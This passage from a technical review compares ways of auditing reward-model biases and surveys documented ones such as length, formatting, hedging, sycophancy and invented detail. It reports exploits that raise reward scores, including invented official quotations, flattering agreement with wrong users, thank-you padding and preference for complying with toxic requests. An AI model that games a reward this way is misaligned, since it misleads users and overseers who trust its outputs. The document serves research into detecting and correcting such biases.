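| hh-rlhf | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
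| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

Raters in hh-rlhf and voters on Reddit, whose upvotes served as choices, both favoured definite answers. PRISM's participants disliked definitive opinions, but they disliked refusals to give one even more. The datasets conflict most clearly on refusals in general. Arena voters strongly disliked them, while hh-rlhf raters preferred them for violent or illegal requests. These results add to the limited evidence on certainty, but they don't show the effect of hedging alone, because the hh-rlhf feature combines uncertainty with deflection.

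Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features in the table are not exactly comparable. Movva and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 mini label the same set of features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Preferences still conflicted, with flippant jokes raising the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowering it on hh-rlhf. Developers often combine such datasets, which would give a reward model contradictory signals.

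The feature names are the least reliable part of the method. For 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment, raters had explained their choices, and the researchers had a language model check whether these explanations mentioned any of the four active features. They did in 60.4% of cases, but four randomly selected inactive features matched 33.3% of the time, which suggests that many of the descriptions are broad enough to fit almost any explanation. The researchers recommend reading examples before relying on a name.

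Reading the pairs was important for the Arena result. Those with the highest values of the refusal feature mostly contained one response that correctly refused a toxic request and another that complied, and voters had usually chosen the one that complied. A reward model trained on the Arena votes picked the right response in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values and retrained the reward model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, still less than half, with no significant change in its other abilities. The feature had allowed the researchers to find the damaging examples directly.

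*Inverse Constitutional AI*, an earlier method in which a language model proposes principles after reading individual pairs of responses, produced no principle showing that Arena voters preferred unsafe responses or Markdown formatting. Across five datasets, 28 of its 50 leading features significantly predicted choices, compared with 43 of 50 from the autoencoder. Many of its features remained significant in a regression that also included the autoencoder's features, so each method found something that the other missed.

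The autoencoder has only 32 features, so it tends to capture common differences. A goblin that appears in one of several hundred responses probably wouldn't get its own feature.

### Searching for what a judge would reject

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues search for faults in a reward model directly. They make two measurements for each candidate feature, using pairs of responses with and without it:

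- R is the average difference in reward, with the feature minus without it.
- J is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with the feature, with ties counting as half.

A feature counts as a bias if the reward model favors it (R above 0) and the judge does not (J below 0.5). The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a substitute for human reflection.

The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, such as requests for a chatbot's opinion of political figures. A language model wrote prompts for each topic, and six open models answered them. Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time, scored the answers.

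1. **Propose.** A language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and lists features that distinguish them. The researchers reversed the scores, so the answers that Skywork liked best appeared to be the worst. This encouraged the language model to look for faults in them. They also avoided mentioning reward model biases, so that it would not just repeat well-known ones. After merging duplicates, they kept 64 candidates.
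2. **Test.** GPT-5 mini rewrites a batch of answers to add each feature, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
3. **Select.** The 16 candidates with the best combinations of high R and low J survive.
4. **Vary.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and these go back to the second step with their parents.

After five rounds of testing, the researchers checked the remaining candidates on new prompts with three rewriters, corrected for multiple tests, and removed duplicates by hand. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

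The candidates are much more specific than the categories in a dictionary. They include ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and offering a silent version of every idea for a TikTok video. The strangest, putting three spaces between words, was derived from a feature that the reward model disliked.

| Round | Feature | Average change in reward (R) | Judge's preference for it (J) |
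|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of features began with a single typo in one sampled answer. The first two features survived although they lowered the reward, probably because the judge penalized them so heavily that few other candidates did better on J. The third happened to raise the reward. The search compared each rewrite with its original, so general polishing by the rewriter could count towards a feature's effect, which is the problem that double rewriting addresses. Polishing is unlikely to explain this result, because only the spacing changed in the published examples. The preference appeared in most but not all conversational topics.

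On questions about made-up events, the search also found that Skywork favoured answers containing a short, unsourced quotation from an official. In one example, the original answer said it had no information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor called Jane Doe. The researchers suspected that this was a special case of a broader bias, so they wrote a new feature by hand for specific, false details that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers with them in only 15.6% of pairs.

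Both findings depend on the topics and the judge. Of seven kinds of formatting, including bold text and lists, Skywork favoured only bold text across a broad mixture of prompts, but it also favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides. A bias confined to a topic outside the 20 would go undetected. People could also dispute the judge's opinion of some candidates. One of the 17 is suggesting that believers in conspiracy theories see a mental health professional if the subject distresses them, which some people would consider good advice and others would find patronizing.

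A bias that the judge shares with the reward model is harder to notice. Suppose a reward model favours padded answers, and the judge also picks them in 55% of pairs. J is then above 0.5, so the search classifies padding as a legitimate preference and discards it.

### How much does the search miss?

Wang and colleagues tested this by adding biases to a reward model's scores. They used the same model in both roles, raising its score for a feature in one role and lowering it in the other, and added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. The features were an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists.

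The proposal step still suggested relevant features when the noise was much larger than the added bias. It worked best when a feature appeared in a moderate share of answers, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. The researchers conclude that the full search probably did not miss any obvious, widespread bias, although they ran only ten trials per condition.

The test is weaker evidence about unexpected biases. Cheerful openings, headings and lists are familiar faults, and a language model might suggest them after barely looking at the scores. The method's success under heavy noise also suggests this. A stricter test would add a bias towards something arbitrary, such as goblins, and include answers that mention them, because the first step can propose only what appears in the samples. Later variations can propose features absent from the samples, as the triple spaces show, which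 may be why repeated rounds seemed to work better than testing the same number of candidates (320) in one round. The researchers ran each version of the search only once, so that comparison is tentative.

He et al. tried to improve the proposals themselves by training their explainer to produce more explanations like those that passed the two-way rewriting test. The trained explainer succeeded 38–48% of the time, compared with 35–38% for open-ended suggestions from GPT-4o and 19–23% for explanations picked from a fixed list of broad attributes. Specific descriptions of a pair therefore predicted the reward model's behaviour better than general categories did.

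From 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the trained explainer produced six suspected biases:

- padding
- formal, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's details back to them
- mentioning applications that nobody asked about
- assertive phrasing
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The last one is a useful find, because a dictionary would count "roughly 80–90% confidence" as caution or miss it. Most of the others are refinements of length, formality and confidence, which auditors already measure.

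The researchers then added these features to rejected responses and trained the reward model on the resulting pairs. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the six biases added only 2.5 points.

### Compared with a fixed dictionary

The methods differ in what they cost, what they can find and how far they depend on another model's opinion.

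| | Fixed dictionary | Proposed programs (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Autoencoder on embeddings (Movva and colleagues) | Evolutionary search (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Building the word list | Proposing and checking the programs | Up to 48,000 labels per dataset to check the names | Rewriting answers and paying the judge |
| What it can find | Categories on the list | Patterns that fit in one line of code | Common differences in content or style | Features that a language model can describe and add |
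| Would a second run agree? | Yes, exactly | The counts would, but the proposals might not | Broadly, but features and names could change | Not necessarily |
| Use of a judge model | None | Checks that each program matches its description | Names and checks features | Decides which preferences are undesirable |

The cost of the evolutionary search, mainly from calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited it to Skywork's reward models. A dictionary can score millions of responses for almost nothing, so it can detect small effects and be rerun after every change to a reward model. It also gives the same results each time. If an evolutionary search finds a triple-space bias in March but not in June, the reward model may have improved, or the second search may never have sampled a response with a typo.

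An auditor can search for new biases occasionally and turn each one found into a permanent check. These checks are easy to write for triple spaces and mentions of goblins, which a short program can count exactly. Invented details are harder to check for, because "the editor said that's false" has the same form whether or not the editor exists, so someone has to check the facts or trust a model to do it.

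## What do methods that look inside the reward model show?

Someone with a copy of a reward model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. A reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token. Internal methods look for patterns in these numbers that people can interpret, such as one that corresponds to hedging, and change these patterns without changing the text.

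### Removing a direction

Most reward models end with a simple calculation. The model takes the activations at the final token, h, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

r = w · h + b

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library of reward-model tools built around this formula. A pattern in the final activations can affect the score only to the extent that it lines up with the weights w.

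A difference-of-means probe is an easy way to find the pattern for a feature. The auditor collects texts that have the feature and texts that lack it, records h for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

p = (mean h with the feature − mean h without it) / length of this difference

The result is a direction of length one. Null-space projection then removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

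h_null = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the activations extend along p, and α sets what fraction of that to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. Substituting h_null into the score formula gives a new score of r − α(p · h)(w · p), so the correction is large only if the text shows the pattern strongly and the reward model gives it weight.

In an invented example, a reward model has just two activations, with w = (0.1, −0.2) and b = 0.

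| Answer | Activations | Score | Activations after projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stated directly | (8, −6) | 2.0 | (8, −6) | 2.0 |
| Right, hedged | (17, 6) | 0.5 | (8, −6) | 2.0 |
| Wrong, stated directly | (4, −3) | 1.0 | (4, −3) | 1.0 |
| Wrong, hedged | (13, 9) | −0.5 | (4, −3) | 1.0 |

The activations for the hedged answers average (15, 7.5) and those for the direct ones (6, −4.5). The difference is (9, 12), which has length 15, so the unit vector in that direction is p = (0.6, 0.8). The right but hedged answer has activations h = (17, 6), so p · h = 0.6 × 17 + 0.8 × 6 = 15. Subtracting 15p from h leaves (8, −6), the same activations as for the direct version. The wrong direct answer scored higher than the right hedged one before the correction, but now the score depends only on correctness.

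In this example, the projection leaves the reward for correctness intact because correctness and hedging lie at right angles. If correct answers also lay further along p than wrong ones, the projection would remove some of that reward.

### Length in five reward models

Fein and colleagues applied this method to five reward models. Three are from the Skywork V2 family, including the model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. The fourth is from AllenAI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

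The length test used school mathematics problems, because padding a correct solution doesn't make it wrong. A Llama model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words. The probe was the difference between the padded and the short correct solutions. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

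| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. It did well on padded solutions only because they were longer, so removing the length bias by projection reduced its accuracy on them to chance.

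The four newer models made the opposite error and penalized padding so heavily that they often preferred a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The drop may also be partly due to clumsier writing, since a language model can make a solution clumsier when it pads it, and the test has no second rewrite to cancel out that effect.

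On the more varied responses of RewardBench 2, the projection cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067. The correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for the AllenAI model and rose slightly for the Skywork models. Fein and colleagues consider these increases a success, because the probe was undoing a penalty on long answers. But all four models already favoured longer responses on this benchmark, so an auditor looking only at the correlation would conclude that the correction had increased the length bias. A reward model can penalize padding in mathematics and still favour longer responses overall, and a single coefficient for length would not show both.

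In a test closer to actual use, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses to the same prompt. For general requests, Fein and colleagues fitted a new probe to the longest and shortest responses to each of 293 prompts. On other prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with the entire gain coming from the DeBERTa model.

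The probe was compared with an earlier correction by Huang and colleagues, which uses only scores and lengths to estimate how scores vary with length across all responses, then subtracts that trend. On the general requests, this correction cut the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to different prompts were pooled, but the average correlation within prompts was 0.116, no better than before. Pooling causes the same problem in a regression without fixed effects. The probe compared responses to the same prompt, so part of its advantage may come from that and not from access to the activations. A text-based correction fitted within prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

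### Hedging and position

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues took four collections of questions with known answers and wrote each answer in a direct version ("The answer is ...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy in picking it over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After projection, no model lost more than 1.8 points.

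The correction also made the models penalize hedging more selectively. Before projection, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version on 99.7% of the questions it could rank correctly in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on 98.6% of those it couldn't. After projection, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The model therefore had some information about which questions it could rank correctly, but a blanket penalty on hedging had hidden it.

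The hedged template is several words longer than the direct one, so the probe may have partly captured length as well as hedging. But it still generalized to responses not built from a template. On RewardBench 2, the projection changed the reward model's preferred response in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred responses at 3.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.40 for the responses they replaced.

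Removing a direction completely can make a reward model worse. In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it could answer. Full projection raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.182 to 0.386 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for the Llama-based one. Half-strength projection (α = 0.5) left the Llama-based model's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.353. An auditor therefore has to tune α for each model, which requires questions with known answers.

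All five reward models also showed position bias, meaning their accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the others tended to favour the first. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, projection using a direction for each position reduced the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left the Llama-based Skywork model's at about 7.6.

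These corrections have little effect on general accuracy. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before projection, 69.3% after projection for length, for position or for all the biases together, and 70.1% after projection for hedging. The formal test was lenient, since it only ruled out a loss of five points or more, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

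### Why the method fails on sycophancy

Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions in which the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is ..."). When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured agreeing with it on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise answer, depending on the model. The researchers then fitted a probe to the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, and removed the direction it found. The table shows how often some of the models favoured agreeing with the user before and after this removal. The right suggestions are for questions that the model had got wrong by itself, where agreeing with the user helps.

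| Reward model and questions | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B), BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B), BigBench | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |
| AllenAI, BigBench | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| AllenAI, mathematics | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

The projection usually removed both rightful and wrongful agreement. In the AllenAI model's mathematics results, it also made wrongful agreement more common.

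A second test helps explain the failure. The researchers trained a classifier on the activations to separate two kinds of text, removed the direction it relied on, and trained another. For padded and short solutions in the AllenAI model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, where 0.5 is guessing, so a single direction held nearly all the information about length. In the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which suggests that this model represents length in several directions. For agreement with wrong and right suggestions, the AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77 even before any direction was removed, so there was no clean direction for unjustified agreement to remove.

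Text features have the same limitation. "You're right" reads the same whether or not the user is right, so an auditor has to check the user's claim.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models, and they doubt that a linear correction could fix this. They measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to a response, relative to the other nine. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that were unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This analysis used only the texts, their reward scores and the language models' probabilities, without any activations from the reward models.

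### Someone has to name the feature first

Researchers fitted each of these probes to pairs of texts they had built to differ in a way a reader could see, pairing a padded solution with a short one, or a hedged answer with a direct one. The probe shows where the reward model represents that difference and lets an auditor remove it. However, auditors can only build such pairs for features they have already thought of. An auditor who had never heard of goblins in metaphors would not collect texts with and without goblins, so they would never fit a goblin probe.

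The texts also determine what the probe measures. If the padded solutions are clumsier as well as longer, p points partly towards clumsiness. Imperfect counterfactual pairs cause the same problem when comparing scores instead of activations.

Nadaf's results suggest that a probe can capture something quite different from the concept it is named after. He extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting texts, added each to the activations of an earlier Skywork model, and measured the change in reward. Adding one unit of "confidence" raised the reward by 0.77, and one unit of "hedging" raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so directions that captured only those qualities should have moved the reward in opposite ways. Both directions probably contain something else that the model rewards.

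### Features that nobody chose in advance

A sparse autoencoder removes the need to name a feature at the start. Movva and colleagues trained theirs on text embeddings, but an auditor can also train one on a reward model's activations. It then rebuilds the activations as a sum of its features. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, Nadaf shows that the score is approximately

r ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ) + a constant

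A feature with strength 2 and w · d = −0.3 therefore lowers the score by 0.6. Later computation can change the effect of a feature in an earlier layer, so to measure that effect the auditor has to switch the feature off and run the rest of the network.

In 2024, two researchers tried this on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on hh-rlhf. They trained autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six layers and examined the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest differences in reward. They used a fast approximation to shortlist 300 features, then switched those off one at a time.

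Features for "I don't know", repeated text and parts of web addresses lowered the reward, while features for exchanges of thanks and for admitting a mistake raised it. The researchers then wrote responses to exploit these preferences. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored lower than a joke about the user's mother. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and so did telling the user that they were right and the chatbot was wrong. Switching off the relevant features usually removed only part of the difference in score, so the features only partly explained these preferences.

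One reader questioned whether the autoencoder was needed, since developers already read high-scoring responses, notice that many are long or contain thanks, and edit an answer to test whether these traits raise its score. The researcher replied that features can suggest hypotheses and reveal what else an edit has changed. For example, someone who shortens a response may delete its final punctuation, which this reward model also rewarded. The researcher conceded that the current version would not find every spurious feature in a large dataset. Nobody compared the two approaches directly. Another reader counted phrases in the training data and found that the counts for web addresses made it easy to see where the reward model had learned to dislike them.

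In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning and trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations as it read them. A small subset of features separated the two groups well. But a classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out texts, and three simple cues (length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer) reached about 0.70. The boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the others, so the features had mostly picked up whether the answer was finished. This was a single small run on an ordinary language model, not a reward model. Still, an auditor can easily run the same text-based check before claiming that an internal feature represents good reasoning.

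*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also used such features to find influential training data. It identified 32 safety-related features in a reward model by comparing chosen and rejected responses. The researchers then reversed the labels of the pairs in which these features most strongly favoured the chosen response. A new reward model trained on the altered data was much worse on safety, but its chat scores changed little.

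### Building the features into the score

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made sparse features part of the reward model itself. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, discarded all the later layers, and trained the reward model to calculate its score as a weighted sum of the features:

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. As in a rubric-based reward model, anyone can read the weights, but these features come from the autoencoder, and GPT-4o names them afterwards from texts that activate them.

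The feature "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.000877, and "ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.000706. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant, the scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while those of all other responses hardly changed.

The feature names may not be accurate. One of the three published examples for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line inviting further questions, so a positive weight on this feature could partly reward friendly endings. Two of the three examples for "calculations and programming" come from answers that end with a boxed result, the same sign of completeness that confounded the reasoning features.

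The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model, so using readable features did not reduce its accuracy. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. The comparison with Skywork is now out of date, because the Llama-based Skywork V2 model that Fein and colleagues tested scores 89.4.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves a language model unchanged, selects 256 sparse directions that differ between good and bad responses, and trains only a small network on top. With about 1,000 labelled examples, it beat most of the conventional reward models in the comparison while training less than 1% as many parameters.

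### Correcting the score without retraining

Other researchers change an existing reward model's activations while it scores a response. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, start from five biases that an auditor working only from text could measure in minutes: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, and the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt. The method then has four steps.

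1. Run 500 benchmark examples through the reward model and record every neuron's activation at the last token.
2. Correlate each neuron's activations with each of the five measurements.
3. Select the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations.
4. When scoring new responses, hold those neurons at their median values, so they no longer vary with the text.

The researchers tried this on GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and on FsfairX. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test in which reward models choose between a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, and the wrong answer does in the Hard split. The length penalty is a text-based alternative that subtracts 0.001 from the score per character.

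| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM with length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM with neurons held fixed | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX with neurons held fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The length penalty gave the best overall accuracy for both models without access to activations, but it also penalizes long answers whose length is justified. A Llama 3 model trained on data labelled by GRM had a 47.5% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate fell to 40.2% with the length penalty and rose to 50.1% with the neurons held fixed. After adjustment for length, however, it was higher with the penalty (44.5%) than with the neurons held fixed (41.9%).

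The method hardly affected FsfairX: the longer response won about 63% of comparisons both before and after. This may be because the automatic search had selected only 0.085% of FsfairX's neurons, compared with 1.7% of GRM's.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to target Markdown formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown and strip the formatting from a copy of each. They then found the ten features that rose most consistently with formatting and set them to zero during scoring. Across six reward models, accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points, without a loss in overall performance.

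Both methods act mainly near the start of the network. Sun and colleagues found most of the formatting features in layers 1 to 3, but they searched only the first ten layers because their autoencoders, which came from the base language model, could not reliably reconstruct the reward model's later activations. Shinoda and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they searched every layer. Most of the neurons they selected were also in early layers, except those for overlap with the prompt in FsfairX. Early layers handle surface properties of text, so they are a plausible place to find exclamation marks and bold text. These results don't show that the bias exists only in early layers, since Fein and colleagues could remove length and hedging from the final layer.

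### What access to the activations adds

Changing a reward model's activations lets an auditor test a feature's causal effect without rewriting the text. Deleting a hedge from medical advice also changes the claim, but projecting hedging out of the activations removes only the model's representation of it and leaves the sentence intact. The test's reliability depends on how accurately the probe identifies that representation.

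An auditor has to change a component's activations to measure its effect on the score. The score is a sum of contributions from the network's components, but the component with the largest contribution isn't necessarily the most important cause. Nadaf compared each component's contribution with the effect of swapping its activations between a chosen and a rejected response. In one pair, the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but swapping its activations had almost no effect. The largest effect, 30.3 points, came from swapping the first layer's activations. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in a second model, ArmoRM. Nadaf tested only three pairs per model, so the exact figures mean little, but they don't support using contributions in place of swaps.

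A successful edit also corrects the reward model without retraining or new human ratings. An auditor can find and remove the direction for words of agency, but the activations don't show whether people would want it removed.

It is also uncertain how well a corrected score holds up under training. Fein and colleagues used corrected scores only to select among finished responses, and Shinoda and colleagues used them to label a fixed set. A language model that trains directly against the corrected score can learn to produce whatever that score still rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes when developers correct for length.

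## Which documented biases would each kind of audit catch?

Researchers have documented several reward model biases well enough to use them to test audit methods. A text audit based on counts should be good at catching biases that are visible in the response itself, such as those toward length and formatting. It should be worse at catching biases that depend on the prompt, the facts or which language model wrote the text, because word counts contain little of this information. Internal methods might fill these gaps, but they also have trouble detecting several of the same biases.

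### Length

Singhal and colleagues showed in 2024 that longer responses are chosen more often in preference data, and that language models trained on such data learn to write longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* recounts that they also tried balancing the training data by length. On WebGPT, a dataset of answers to questions researched online, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing except length. Bu and colleagues later repeated the balancing on the same dataset and measured an accuracy drop of only 3.2 points.

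Current reward models no longer share one simple preference about length. The newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested penalized padding in mathematics but favoured longer responses in general. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a 2026 finding by Zhao and colleagues that the relationship between score and length flattens beyond about 100 tokens in an uncorrected reward model. An auditor can use word counts to detect all of this by fitting a separate coefficient for each kind of task and allowing for a nonlinear relationship. An internal method mainly adds a way to remove the preference.

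### Formatting

Formatting is easy to test because an auditor can remove the bold markers from a response without changing its words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, built 200 pairs for each of several patterns by removing the pattern from a response that contained it. The table shows how often three reward models, and GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, preferred the version with the pattern. Ties count as half, so a model with no preference would score 50%.

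| | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| NCSOFT | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |

All four reward models favoured bold text but differed on almost everything else, so an auditor can't assume that a bias in one model exists in another. NCSOFT's debiased version of FsfairX has a weaker preference for bold text than the original but a stronger one for lists. Zhang and colleagues note that the retraining did not address formatting.

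Very little data can create such a preference. The researchers removed every example containing the pattern from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which only the chosen response had a list. The reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the dataset, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. A feature this rare would barely affect R², but counting how often the response with the list is chosen would reveal the pattern immediately, because it is chosen every time.

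Style bias has persisted in newer reward models, and a good average score can mask it. One model that led RM-Bench chose the right answer in 89% of pairs when the style favoured that answer, but in only 46.6% when the style favoured the wrong one. As with length bias, an auditor can find it without internal methods, although those methods can help reduce it.

### Overconfidence

Leng and colleagues (2025) documented this bias by adding a statement of confidence to otherwise identical responses. Reward models gave higher scores when the stated number was higher. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also penalized hedging in correct answers. The researchers argued that a good reward model should rank four versions of an answer as follows:

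right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five of their models scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when hedged, which violates the last part of this order.

Counting hedges and boosters would show that a reward model penalizes hedging, but judging whether the penalty is a fault requires questions with known answers. A list of hedges would miss the bias that Leng and colleagues found, because it involves confidence expressed as a number, so stated percentages need a separate count. Fein and colleagues' probes made the penalty more selective, but checking the probes also required known answers.

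### Agreement with the user

In a 2023 audit, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of raters' choices. Preference data still has this problem. In a 2026 analysis cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred responses across several datasets were significantly more validating and less direct than the others. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also often favoured agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion.

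Counting words cannot reliably detect agreement with the user, because the auditor has to compare the response with what the user said. A language model can label agreement, but the result depends on the definition. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyzes 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. It compares whether each response endorsed what the person had done with a verdict on who was at fault, requested separately from the same language model. The two measures matched for only 72.1% of responses. After controls for the prompt and the language model, endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest, but the verdicts had no reliable link to length. Only the first measure would therefore give an auditor reason to worry that a length penalty might encourage agreement.

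Probes have had mixed results. The probes Fein and colleagues fitted usually removed justified agreement along with unjustified agreement. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) instead subtracted a probe's sycophancy score from the reward, then used the corrected reward to choose the best of up to 32 pieces of feedback on a poem. With one reward model, choosing from more candidates increased flattery under the original reward and reduced it under the corrected one. With another, the original reward already reduced flattery, and the correction reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the quality of the chosen feedback, so the correction may also have removed deserved praise.

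### Invented detail

A reward model can score well on a test of factual accuracy and still favour invented details. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues found to have this bias picked the one accurate response out of four 84.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Some of the inaccurate responses came from language models that the researchers had told to make subtle errors. One answer about cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus", which does not exist. Reward models detected these errors more easily than errors that language models made without being told to. An audit that relied only on planted errors would therefore overestimate how well a reward model detects false statements.

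A text audit needs a fact check to find a bias toward invented detail, and fact checks can be unreliable. Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort responses by accuracy, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate response in each set of four. They discarded about 30% of the sets because the two models disagreed. An auditor fitting a probe for invented detail would need the same accuracy labels.

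### Preference for the base model's outputs

Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text from the language model they were built on. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models, converted each reward model's scores into ranks, and compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. This comparison removes the effect of quality, because if Qwen's answers were better, every reward model should rank them higher.

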